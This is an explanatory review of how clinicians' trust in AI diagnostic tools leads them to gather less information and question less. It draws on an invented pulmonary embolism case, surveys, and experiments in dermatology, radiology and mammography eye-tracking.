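# Diagnostic dependence: how trust in an AI tool leads clinicians to gather less information and question less

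## What diagnostic dependence is

Diagnostic dependence means that a clinician gathers less information about a patient and thinks less critically because an AI tool has given an answer or the clinician expects it to. This saves time and may do no harm when the tool is right, but when it is wrong, the clinician may have skipped the question or test that would have exposed the mistake. Doctors stopped investigating too early and settled on wrong answers long before they had AI, so the hard part of studying dependence is working out how much the tool contributes.

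### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old woman comes to a walk-in clinic with a cough, a slight fever and chest pain that sharpens when she breathes in. Her X-ray shows a small hazy patch at the base of the left lung. The doctor types all this into a chatbot, which rates pneumonia as by far the most likely diagnosis, gives reasons and suggests an antibiotic. He normally asks patients with this kind of chest pain about recent operations and long journeys, and looks at their legs, but this time he does neither and sends her home with antibiotics. He therefore misses that she had a knee operation three weeks ago and that her calf is swollen. She has a pulmonary embolism, a clot from a leg vein that has lodged in her lung, which can cause the same cough, fever and X-ray shadow as pneumonia. A CT scan of the lung's arteries would have shown it.

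Diagnosis has four steps, though doctors move back and forth between them. The clinician gathers information from the patient's account, the examination and tests; forms hypotheses about the cause; looks for findings that would distinguish between them; and reaches a conclusion. Here the doctor gathered only part of the information he usually would. The chatbot supplied the only hypothesis, and because he had no other to test it against, he went straight to the conclusion.

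The two parts of dependence, gathering less information and questioning less, occur at different points in that sequence, and either can occur without the other. The doctor could have asked about the operation and seen the calf, but still dismissed both because the chatbot's answer was pneumonia. Or he could have read the answer with suspicion and found nothing wrong with it, since pneumonia does fit the findings he had typed in. The operation was missing from both the chatbot's input and his own thinking because he had not asked about it. A clinician who gathers less information gives the tool less to work from and has less to check its answer against.

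AHRQ, the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes the wider change in the clinician's job as a move "from decision-maker to AI reviewer". The clinician accepts, rejects or revises a diagnosis or draft that the tool has produced, instead of producing one from scratch. A reviewer starts near the end of the four steps and can choose whether to go back and do the earlier ones.

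### The names the evidence goes by

"Diagnostic dependence" is a descriptive phrase, not an established technical term, and interview studies with doctors describe the same worry under other labels. *General Practitioners’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems* calls it "diagnostic bias"; one participant thought that a GP who had received an AI system's suggestions might not consider other diagnoses. *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* has a theme called AI dependency, under which one physician predicted, "I simply wouldn't check it anymore". These are doctors' fears about what they or their colleagues would do, not observations of what they did.

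"Dependency" is a contested word. *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students*, a review about students, separates routine help with tasks such as summarising from a dependency in which the user finds it hard to stop or checks less critically. The same distinction applies to clinicians. A doctor who consults the chatbot about every patient but still looks at every swollen leg uses it heavily without depending on it in the sense meant here. Reliance is the general word for what a clinician does with a tool's output, while trust is what they believe about the tool.

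Most of the evidence goes by three other names: automation bias, complacency and overreliance.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence, even evidence that contradicts it. Suppose the nurse had recorded an oxygen level too low for such a small patch of pneumonia to explain. A doctor who saw that number but still trusted the chatbot's answer over it would be showing automation bias.

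Complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. Suppose the chatbot had been right about the last two hundred coughs, and the doctor had stopped reading past the first line of its replies. AHRQ notes that people monitor automation poorly especially when it is highly reliable, because rare errors give them little reason to stay alert. Checking a reliable tool less is sensible, and it becomes complacency only when the doctor checks less than the tool's error rate on that kind of case warrants. The chatbot's record on two hundred ordinary coughs is weak evidence of how reliable it is for a patient three weeks out from surgery.

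Overreliance is the loosest of the three. Authors use it for following a tool further than its accuracy justifies, whatever the reason.

The resulting mistakes are called commission errors and omission errors. A commission error is following wrong advice from the tool, as the doctor did when he treated pneumonia. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. The case would involve an omission error if the doctor had instead relied on software that scans patient records and warns when someone is at high risk of a clot. Because the knee operation took place at another hospital, it would be missing from the record and no warning would appear. The doctor would take the lack of a warning as reassurance, never think of a clot, and send the patient home just as sick, though the tool had given no bad advice for anyone to question.

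The terms premature closure and anchoring come from the general study of diagnostic error. Premature closure is settling on a diagnosis before gathering enough evidence to support it, as the doctor did when he settled on pneumonia before asking about the leg. Anchoring is staying too close to the first answer one has seen. The doctor would have been anchoring if the patient had mentioned her calf on the way out and he had decided that she must have strained it while favouring the bad knee. Both errors can happen without AI, since he might have thought of pneumonia from the X-ray alone. AI changes where the first answer comes from and how complete it looks.

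*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a user study with kidney specialists and obstetricians, warns that junior clinicians may treat the system's output as "a verified conclusion rather than a hypothesis to be tested", and so stop considering other diagnoses too early. This is an interpretation of what the researchers observed, and the paper gives no measured rate for it. It still describes the problem well, since the doctor treated the chatbot's hypothesis as the conclusion.

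### Where the idea came from

The concept of automation bias came to medicine from aviation research, as two surgeons, Vaishya and Vaish (2026), describe in their editorial *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley classified people's interactions with automation as use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse covers overreliance, which leads to errors of both commission and omission. The editorial also cites a 1999 paper by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, which observed that operators may treat an automated output as a substitute for their own search and analysis, when it should be one input among many. This behavior is very nearly what we now call diagnostic dependence.

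According to Vaishya and Vaish, the US Federal Aviation Administration has repeatedly told operators in written guidance that pilots must keep up their manual flying and continuously check whether automated outputs are reasonable.

The parallel is limited because a pilot who doubts an automated reading can often check another instrument that is already on. In the invented case, the evidence against pneumonia wasn't on any screen, and someone had to ask a question or examine the patient's leg to get it. Findings about people who ignore contrary evidence in front of them therefore do not establish what happens when that evidence has yet to be collected. Medicine needs its own studies of that.

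### The test the evidence has to pass

A clinician's error after a wrong suggestion from an AI tool, such as a missed clot, shows dependence only if the clinician would have searched or questioned more without the tool.

Perhaps the doctor would not have asked about legs even without the chatbot, because he always thinks of pneumonia when he sees a hazy patch. In that case, the chatbot merely agreed with him. Or perhaps he asked, examined the calf and seriously considered a clot, but let a tool that is usually right sway a close decision. The advice then contributed to his error, but he had investigated as thoroughly as he usually does. The case counts as dependence only if he skipped a question or a check that he would otherwise have made.

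Nobody can run the same consultation twice, so researchers study diagnostic dependence by comparing groups. In the cleanest design, they randomly assign clinicians to diagnose the same cases with or without the tool, then record which questions the clinicians ask, which tests they order, and which parts of the record they open before reaching a diagnosis. To study how clinicians evaluate the tool's answers, researchers also plant wrong ones and record who catches them.

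Many experiments measure how advice affects a diagnosis, but not whether it makes doctors look less closely. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes one in which radiologists and doctors in internal and emergency medicine looked at chest X-rays accompanied by diagnostic advice. The researchers varied whether the advice was correct and whether it was labeled as coming from an AI system or a fellow radiologist. Varying the accuracy can show how much bad advice changes a diagnosis, and varying the label can show whether doctors defer to AI in particular or to any confident colleague. Neither shows how closely the same doctor would have studied the X-ray with no advice. An experiment that Vaishya and Vaish cite has the same limitation. Clinicians became less accurate when the AI recommendation was incorrect, which shows that the advice influenced them but not whether they had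 stopped examining the evidence themselves.

Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, comes closer than most to defining automation bias by what the clinician would have concluded alone. The definition includes reduced scrutiny, and also going along with the tool when the clinician's own judgment "would lead to a different and correct conclusion". But a definition that looks for wrong outcomes will miss many cases of dependence. A doctor who has stopped checking a tool is dependent on it even when the tool happens to be right, and no error will reveal this. Counting errors can thus overstate dependence, by including mistakes the clinician would have made anyway, and understate it, by leaving out unchecked answers that were correct.

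Counting the tests a clinician orders can mislead as a measure of dependence. One GP in the interview study expected AI to recommend examinations that he or she would have put last, leading to more testing. A clinician might order five investigations from the tool's list and appear thorough, yet ask none of the questions that used to come first. Simple rates of agreement with the tool are no better. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that scoring clinicians on trust, reliance and acceptance overlooks both the ways AI fails to help them and the ways they use it well.

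The test also distinguishes dependence from deskilling, a lasting loss of unaided ability after long use of a tool. *AI-driven healthcare* makes a similar distinction between the immediate risk of a diagnostic error and a gradual weakening of judgment. The doctor in the invented case knows how to look for a clot, and if the chatbot had been down that morning, he would have asked about her operation. After some years of not asking, he might not think of the question even with the chatbot switched off, which would be deskilling. Detecting that requires comparing the clinician's unaided work now with their unaided work before the tool arrived. Dependence could plausibly lead to deskilling, but it can begin in the first week a doctor has the tool.

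### The tools, and how many clinicians use them

Clinicians can come to depend in different ways on the kinds of tool that appear throughout the research. Image-detection software marks suspicious areas on a scan, a radiograph or live video from inside the bowel, and clinicians may be tempted to search the marked areas and skim the rest. Risk alerts use the patient's record to calculate how likely a condition is, such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and show a warning when the likelihood passes a threshold. Most of the time they show nothing, so the danger is largely that a clinician will take the lack of a warning as evidence that the patient doesn't have the condition.

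Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models (LLMs), a kind of AI that answers in fluent text. They cover far more of the diagnostic sequence than the other two, since a single reply can contain the hypotheses, the reasoning and the plan. Vaishya and Vaish argue that when a recommendation is fluent and coherent, clinicians put less effort into producing an alternative and so are more likely to accept it uncritically. Their argument is plausible, but it appears in an editorial, which can't establish it.

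The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Over 80% said they use AI professionally, double the share in 2023. Much of this use has little to do with diagnosis. AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* reports that 39% use it to summarise research and standards of care, 28% for billing codes and visit notes, and only 17% for what the survey calls assistive diagnosis.

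The true figure is probably higher than 17%, because a doctor who looks up a puzzling symptom in a research summary may not think of it as assistive diagnosis. Other surveys that ask about particular tasks get higher numbers. HealthDay's *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (2026) reports a West Health-Gallup survey of 1,007 clinicians in which 76% of primary care doctors said they use AI to gather information about symptoms and conditions, and 53% had used it to review patients' test results or imaging. One in five of all the clinicians surveyed had received formal training in AI.

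Usage logs, unlike surveys, don't depend on what people remember and admit to. The largest set comes from OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinical questions. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that its monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Diagnosis accounted for 13.9% of physicians' queries and 17.3% of nurse practitioners', according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the study's co-authors, but it did not fund the research. Clinicians with under ten years in practice sent 43.4 queries a month each, compared with 29.9 for those with twenty years or more, so the heaviest users had the least experience to check an answer against. The logs don't record what clinicians did after reading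 a reply, or which questions they never asked the patient.

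## How trust in a tool forms and when it is too high

How much clinicians trust a tool often differs from how much they rely on it. A doctor can think highly of a chatbot and still examine the patient's legs out of habit, or can doubt it but accept its answer because the waiting room is full.

Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but to measure reliance they have to watch people make decisions, so more of the evidence comes from questionnaires. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 57 measured trust. In 41 of the 57, participants rated their own trust or something close to it, such as confidence in the tool. Researchers observed behavior in 17, for example by counting how often clinicians overrode the tool, and only 6 used a measure that considered whether the tool was right. Without such a measure, researchers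 can't tell whether trust is too high, because a clinician who accepts nineteen out of twenty answers may be using an excellent tool sensibly.

### Stated trust and actual reliance

When researchers measure both in the same people, the link is weak. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). The dermatologists then saw an AI system's rating and could move the slider. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate, but not that the researchers had made it wrong on five particular images. A short questionnaire, with items such as "I believe in the system", measured their trust. The slider measured their reliance, through a score called weight of advice:

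weight of advice = (second rating − first rating) / (AI rating − first rating)

A dermatologist who started at 40, saw an AI rating of 80 and moved to 50 would score 0.25, having moved 10 of the 40 points toward the AI's rating. The average score was only about 0.1. Differences in stated trust explained 5.8% of the variation in scores, so how much dermatologists claimed to trust the AI was a poor predictor of how far they would move.

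Weight of advice doesn't show whether dermatologists were right to move toward the AI's rating, so the researchers also looked at cases where only the dermatologist or only the AI was initially right. Dermatologists who started out wrong when the AI was right switched to the right answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). Those who started out right when the AI was wrong gave up the right answer in 82 of 569 cases (14%). Ratings near the middle of the slider counted as wrong, so some of these switches were small moves by undecided dermatologists. Dermatologists who trusted the AI more were more likely to accept a good correction, but also to abandon a correct answer.

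These specialists mostly trusted the AI too little. They kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 1,245 times, far more often than wrong advice misled them. The AI raised their accuracy by only about one percentage point.

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study by Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), shows that a clinician can doubt an AI's answer and still go along with it. Fifty-nine nurses and nine physicians each read 21 written cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from an LLM. The advice was wrong by design in 11 of the cases. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and answered questions about their trust in it on a seven-point scale. They trusted the wrong advice less, by about 0.8 points, but still accepted half of it (374 of 748 recommendations). The 50% figure may not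 carry over to a clinic, because participants came from a paid online panel that didn't verify their credentials, and they risked losing points in a game rather than harming a patient.

### A run of right answers, and a confident tone

The most obvious reason to trust a tool is that it has been right before. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, participants learned after every case whether the AI had been right. For each extra point of trust in one recommendation, trust in the next was about a quarter of a point higher, even though the patients were unrelated. Over the whole session, trust fell by only about half a point, although the AI was wrong more often than it was right. Both sets of cases opened with four correct recommendations, which may have given participants a good early impression of the AI, but the experiment can't confirm this because no group started with errors.

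Trust can also fall too far. Strong and colleagues found studies in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw the tool make mistakes, even though its overall performance was still within the expected range.

A short run of correct answers is weaker evidence of a tool's accuracy than it feels. A tool that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of getting twenty independent cases in a row right (0.95^20), and a tool that is right 99% of the time has an 82% chance. A doctor who has seen twenty correct answers has some reason to think the tool is the more accurate one, but could easily be using the one that makes five times as many mistakes.

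Tone gives even less information about accuracy, but it does affect trust. The best recent evidence comes from a study of skin disease by Orson Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. People without medical training had to decide whether a mole was cancerous, while primary care clinicians had the harder task of listing the diseases that might explain a skin image. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that the lay participants trusted an LLM's explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found vague or generic ones more convincing. With an LLM's help, they also became more confident in their wrong answers. A vague explanation may persuade people partly because it contains few claims that could be wrong.

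The lay participants became more accurate overall, but mainly because they deferred to a model that was usually right. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told Zewe that a wrong model hurt their performance more than a right one helped it. The clinicians resisted wrong advice much better. Xu attributes this to clinicians already having a diagnosis in mind and checking the AI against it, whereas lay people use the AI's explanation to form an opinion. The two groups did different tasks, which could account for part of the difference.

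### Explanations

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help clinicians notice an AI tool's mistakes, as many designers hope. Strong and colleagues found 53 studies in which explanations or displays of uncertainty were a prominent feature. Thirty-eight reported that these made the AI easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate, and 22 found that the format mattered, with some formats adding to clinicians' mental load or making them rely on the tool too much. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues note in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* that explanations increase dermatologists' confidence and trust in an AI's decisions. This increase is an improvement only if dermatologists trusted the AI too little to begin with.

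In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases with no AI help or with one of three outputs from GPT-4, an older LLM: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning toward one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Accuracy was 5.0 points higher with the plain diagnosis and 2.5 points higher with the list, but either gain could have been due to chance.

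Radiologists matched GPT-4's wrong diagnoses more often when it gave a ranked list than when it used either of the other two formats. This is surprising because doctors learn to list alternative diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. When the top item on the list was wrong, the radiologists' final answer matched it in 63% of cases if the accompanying explanation was sound and in 80% if it wasn't, compared with 25% to 31% for the other formats. Some of them might have made the same mistake unaided, so a match doesn't prove that they followed the AI, but the results suggest that a ranked list doesn't ensure that doctors consider the alternatives.

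The 12-point gain is also hard to attribute to the format alone, because some radiologists received more accurate advice than others. GPT-4 was right on 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis and 65% for the top item on its list. When the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared. But this also excluded the cases where the format could matter most, and a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favored step-by-step reasoning.

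The clinicians in the *Nature Medicine* study did best with the AI's prediction and no explanation, and an LLM's explanations helped them least. The two studies differ in the specialty, the images and the kind of explanation, and any of these could account for the conflict. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, explanations even helped people with no medical training who were reading radiology reports. On tasks where both they and the AI had been wrong, seeing the explanation for the AI's wrong prediction led them to the right answer, apparently by making them reconsider.

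An explanation can reveal a mistake in how the tool used its information, but it may not reveal missing information, such as the knee operation that the doctor in the invented case never asked about.

### Inexperience

*Do as AI say*, an experiment on how physicians respond to diagnostic advice, raises the possibility that less experienced physicians are more prone to rely on it. The evidence is better for physicians who are unfamiliar with the kind of case at hand, and years in practice seem to matter less. Küper and colleagues found that longer experience was associated with only very slightly less reliance, and dermatologists in their first five years gained about as much accuracy from the AI as their seniors. In the *Nature Medicine* study, the people who did worst without AI deferred to it most.

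Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (2021), in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, tested 50 GPs, who are not skin specialists. Each GP diagnosed ten lesions alone and then again with a diagnosis from a fictitious AI. Correct diagnoses rose from 74% to 87% on five everyday lesions where the AI was right, but fell from 46% to 22% on the two lesions where it was wrong. Because the same GPs had just diagnosed these lesions without help, the results are good evidence that the AI's advice caused the fall.

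Only 10% of the GPs correctly rejected the wrong diagnoses. They tended to use a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, regularly and to feel more confident in dermatology. Age and general willingness to trust new devices made little difference. This is based on about five doctors and two lesions, and some of the researchers worked for Skin Analytics, a company with a commercial interest in such tools.

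Other early work also found that AI could mislead clinicians. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites a multicenter randomized vignette study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI model. The clinicians in the *Nature Medicine* study were misled less, but this doesn't show that clinicians can no longer be misled. How well they resist depends on how hard the case is for them and how plausible the wrong answer looks, and both vary between experiments.

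### When a check is worth its cost

Simple arithmetic shows when a check is worthwhile. Let r be the chance that the tool is right, d the chance that a check will find an error if there is one, L the harm from an undetected error, and c the burden of the check, including the doctor's time and any delay, discomfort or risk to the patient.

A check prevents harm only if the tool is wrong, which has a chance of 1 − r, and the check then finds the error, which has a chance of d. Multiplying these gives the chance that the check helps, and multiplying by L gives the harm it can be expected to prevent. The clinician should check if that is more than the cost:

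(1 − r) × d × L > c

Suppose a check finds 60% of errors (d = 0.6). If the tool is right 95% of the time, the expected benefit of checking is 0.05 × 0.6 × L, or 0.03L. At 99%, it is 0.01 × 0.6 × L, or 0.006L, a fifth as much. If the burden of checking is 0.01L, the check is worth doing with the first tool but not the second, and the break-even accuracy is about 98.3%. Some of the reduced checking that worries people about AI is therefore reasonable.

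The value of d depends on what the check is and who does it. Rereading the chatbot's reasoning about the woman with the cough would have had almost no chance of revealing her clot, while asking about recent operations would have taken ten seconds and had a good chance of revealing it. If a specialist's second look at a mole finds 60% of errors and a novice's finds 20%, the novice's look is worth a third as much. A novice may therefore have a decent reason not to look again, but when an error would be serious, it makes sense to find a better check, such as asking a colleague.

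The formula omits some effects of checking. A check can raise a false alarm that leads a doctor to abandon a correct answer, which would add to c. Checking can also help the doctor learn how reliable the tool is, which adds to the benefit of checking because a doctor who never checks has no good way to find out what r is.

### When the average misleads

In the formula, r is the chance that the tool is right about this patient, but a clinician usually has only an average over many patients. Suppose a tool is right about 99% of ordinary patients, who make up 95% of the total, and 80% of the rest. Its average is about 98%. With d at 0.6, a clinician using that average values a check at 0.012L and will skip any check with a burden of 0.02L. That is the right decision for an ordinary patient. For the other patients, the check is worth 0.12L, six times its burden, so the clinician trusts the tool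 too much even though they have its average right.

Dermatology has a well-documented example. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) reports that SkinGPT-4, which diagnoses skin disease from images, is less accurate on darker skin because it was trained mostly on images of lighter skin. *CAMEO* (2026) reports the same imbalance in most datasets for skin cancer and wound care, and says that the resulting models miss early disease in darker-skinned patients. It adds that redness is harder to see on darker skin, so inflammatory diseases often go undiagnosed or look milder than they are. A doctor's own visual check could therefore also be less effective in the patients for whom the tool is less accurate.

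A clinician who notices that a patient is unusual also has a reason to trust the tool less, whether or not the tool signals low confidence. According to Zewe, the AI systems in the *Nature Medicine* study did better than people when the signs of disease were subtle, but much worse when a patient had atypical symptoms or the image contained unrelated features.

Clinicians report adjusting their trust to the patient. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 clinicians, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments at one US health system. Seventy-five percent said they would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient on a ward, and 47% for a patient who was getting worse. Only 44% said so for a critically ill patient, and the same share for an emergency patient whose problem nobody had yet identified.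 Choudhury and colleagues found that participants trusted the AI about half a point less on cases they considered harder to diagnose.

More caution with sicker patients makes sense because L is larger, but a larger L is a reason to check more, not a reason to think the tool is wrong more often. Calibrated trust would fall only if the tool were less accurate for those patients, and the survey had no data on that. Its questions were about hypothetical patients, and 35 of the 57 respondents had never used AI in clinical practice, so it measures the trust clinicians expect to feel and doesn't directly measure reliance. Worryingly, clinicians also said they would trust AI most with patients who look stable, which would include a woman who walks into a clinic with a cough and a slight fever.

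### Learning from contrary evidence

Trust that starts too high would matter less if clinicians corrected it as results came in. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether they do in two experiments on treatment rather than diagnosis, with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients in sequence, all with an invented disease. An AI had labeled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

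In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the drug's true effectiveness was 50 on the researchers' scale of 0 to 100. In the second, 70% recovered either way, which means the drug had no effect.

| Experiment | AI label | Share of patients treated | Effectiveness as physicians judged it | True effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
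| First | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Second | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels when deciding whom to treat, and at the end they still believed the drug worked better in the patients labeled as sensitive. In the second experiment, they also believed that a drug with no effect worked. After the first experiment, they rated the reliability of the AI's classification at an average of 3.65 out of 5, above the neutral midpoint, although 60 outcomes had contradicted it. The researchers didn't repeat the question in the second experiment. As with the dermatologists, stated trust predicted behavior poorly. The physicians who rated the AI as unreliable followed its labels about as much as those who rated it highly.

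Part of the reason may be that following the labels changed the results the physicians saw. In the first experiment, treating 89% of the 30 patients labeled "sensitive" and 56% of the others would produce about 19 recoveries in the first group and about 14 in the second. A physician who only noticed which group did better would conclude that the AI had been right. To see that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare the two groups' treated patients with each other, do the same for their untreated patients, and leave enough "sensitive" patients untreated for the comparison. The same could happen in diagnosis if doctors order fewer tests for patients whom a tool calls healthy, and so find less disease among them.

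The experiments don't show that participants made the mistake because the labels came from an AI. No group saw the same labels from a human, and in an earlier version of the study, members of the public made the same mistake. Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that deferring to a classification could be reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the disease, the drug or how the system works, and that real doctors would have a patient's history to consult.

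But the task was easier than practice in one respect, because the physicians learned the outcome of every decision immediately. In practice, the doctor who sent the woman home with antibiotics would learn of the clot only if she came back to him or another hospital told him.

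## Less information gathering

A doctor who trusts a tool has a reason to stop gathering information sooner, but that doesn't prove that doctors do so. Experiments like the one by Choudhury and colleagues can't settle the question, because the participants judged finished case descriptions and couldn't question a patient or order tests.

Some researchers measure information gathering directly by tracking radiologists' eyes with a camera, counting questions and tests in simulated consultations, or timing how long people spend using a drug reference.

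These measures can disagree. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* describes an experiment on choosing job applicants with an AI system, in which one group learned beforehand that the system made errors. At one level of the available information, this group spent about half as long as the control group (121 seconds against 234 on average) but clicked more often (33 times against 28). Individuals varied widely, so these differences may mean little. Still, a researcher could conclude that the warning made people check less or more, depending on which measure they used.

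### When the AI misses a cancer

The most direct evidence that clinicians look less when they use AI comes from mammography. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the breast screening programme of the UK's National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each read the same 60 mammograms twice, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system from Lunit. The system scored suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and marked those scoring at least 10.

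The researchers chose the mammograms so that the AI would often be wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 of the 40 women who had it and raised a false alarm for 14 of the 20 healthy women.

*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that on the 14 cancers the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers found to five or six. On these mammograms, the rate of fixations, moments when the eye rests on one spot long enough to take in detail, also fell from 0.47 per second to 0.44. The paper interprets this as reduced search effort that left cancers undetected.

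The extra misses were omission errors, but it is less clear that the readers made them because they searched less.

### Whether less looking explains the missed cancers

The fixation rate fell by about 6%, which in a 25-second reading amounts to less than one fixation (0.03 per second × 25 seconds = 0.75). Pesapane, a breast radiologist, writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that eye tracking "explained the mechanism" behind the lost sensitivity, but the drop is too small to support so strong a claim. His advice to form a reading before opening the AI's output may well still be good.

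A rough calculation shows the size of the mismatch. Suppose that every fixation has the same independent chance of catching the cancer. Without AI, the readers missed 29% of these cancers. With 6% fewer fixations, the share they missed would be:

0.29^(0.44/0.47) ≈ 0.31

Sensitivity would therefore fall from 71% to about 69%. For it to fall to 39%, the readers would have had to make about 60% fewer fixations. On these assumptions, the measured change in looking accounts for two or three of the 32 lost percentage points.

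Some fixations matter more than others, though. If a reader missed the one fixation that would have landed on the tumor, they could miss the cancer while the average rate hardly changed. Researchers who study missed findings therefore examine where the reader looked. In a search error, the reader never looks at the abnormality. In a recognition error, the reader looks at it too briefly to notice anything, and in a decision error, the reader looks long enough but judges the spot harmless. An average rate for the whole reading can't separate these errors. If the readers made decision errors, they had gathered the information and then dismissed it, perhaps because the AI hadn't marked the spot.

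The readers may also have become less willing to recall women for further tests. On the 14 healthy women for whom the AI raised a false alarm, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. Automation bias would have led them to follow the AI's marks and recall more of these women. If the readers wanted stronger evidence before recalling anyone in the second session, they would catch fewer cancers and raise fewer false alarms, as happened in these two groups, even if their eyes moved over the images exactly as before.

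The readers' fixations on the false-alarm cases were slightly shorter with AI, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Hall quotes the researchers as saying this indicates a "quicker, more superficial review" of the false marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the same durations for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports them for the false alarms. If the abstract is right, the readers looked more briefly at these mammograms with AI and judged them better.

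One of the mammograms, reproduced by AuntMinnie, suggests a reason. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area in this healthy woman when they worked alone, and two did with AI. The AI had marked three regions, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. The researchers counted this as a false positive because the woman was healthy, but an experienced reader may have found such low scores reassuring. In that case the advice was better than the term "false positive" suggests, and the readers were right to spend less time on the mammogram. The scores on the other 13 mammograms may have been higher, though.

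### The order of the readings and the choice of cases

Every reader worked without AI first and with it second, and no group read the mammograms twice without AI. The effect of the AI therefore can't be separated from the effects of anything else that changed between the sessions. The readers may have cared less about a set they had already read, become more relaxed about the eye tracker, or decided they had recalled too many women the first time.

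The best argument against such an explanation is that fixations changed only when the AI was wrong. Readers who were bored the second time should also have looked less at the 26 cancers that the AI detected, but Hall reports that correct suggestions did not change how readers looked at the mammograms. This supports the researchers' case but doesn't settle it, because a change of 0.03 fixations per second is small enough to appear in one group of mammograms and escape detection in another by chance. The set also had only six mammograms on which the AI correctly marked nothing.

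The set was also very unlike ordinary screening. Two-thirds of the women had cancer, and the AI was wrong about 28 of the 60. Wolfe, a professor of ophthalmology and radiology at Harvard, used 0.4% as a rough figure for how many women in North American screening have the disease, in a comment on another study in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). He added that readers miss a larger share of cancers as the disease becomes rarer. The readers in the experiment thus had unusually good reason to keep looking, and to doubt the AI if they noticed how often it was wrong. Both would tend to make the experiment understate how much readers relax with a reliable tool in a real clinic.

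Other differences could make the study overstate the effect. The readers had little experience with AI, and with practice they might learn which cancers it tends to miss. The fall from 71% to 39% applies only to cancers that the AI missed, so it isn't the change in sensitivity for a whole screening programme.

### Narrower search with better results

A year earlier, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues found in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* that radiologists could look at less of the breast and become more accurate. Twelve breast screening radiologists from ten institutions read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without an AI system. With AI, the share of the breast close to a point where their eyes had rested fell from 11.1% to 9.5%, while the time they spent looking at the cancers rose from 4.4 seconds to 5.4.

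The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a reader gives a higher suspicion rating to a randomly chosen woman with cancer than to a randomly chosen woman without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AI raised the AUC from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but either of these gains on its own could have been due to chance.

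Coverage fell by 14% in relative terms, more than the 6% fall in fixation rate that Taib and colleagues recorded. The two measures aren't equivalent, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that every reduction in looking is harmful. The radiologists took about as long with AI as without it (30.8 seconds against 29.4), so they weren't rushing, but they spent the time differently.

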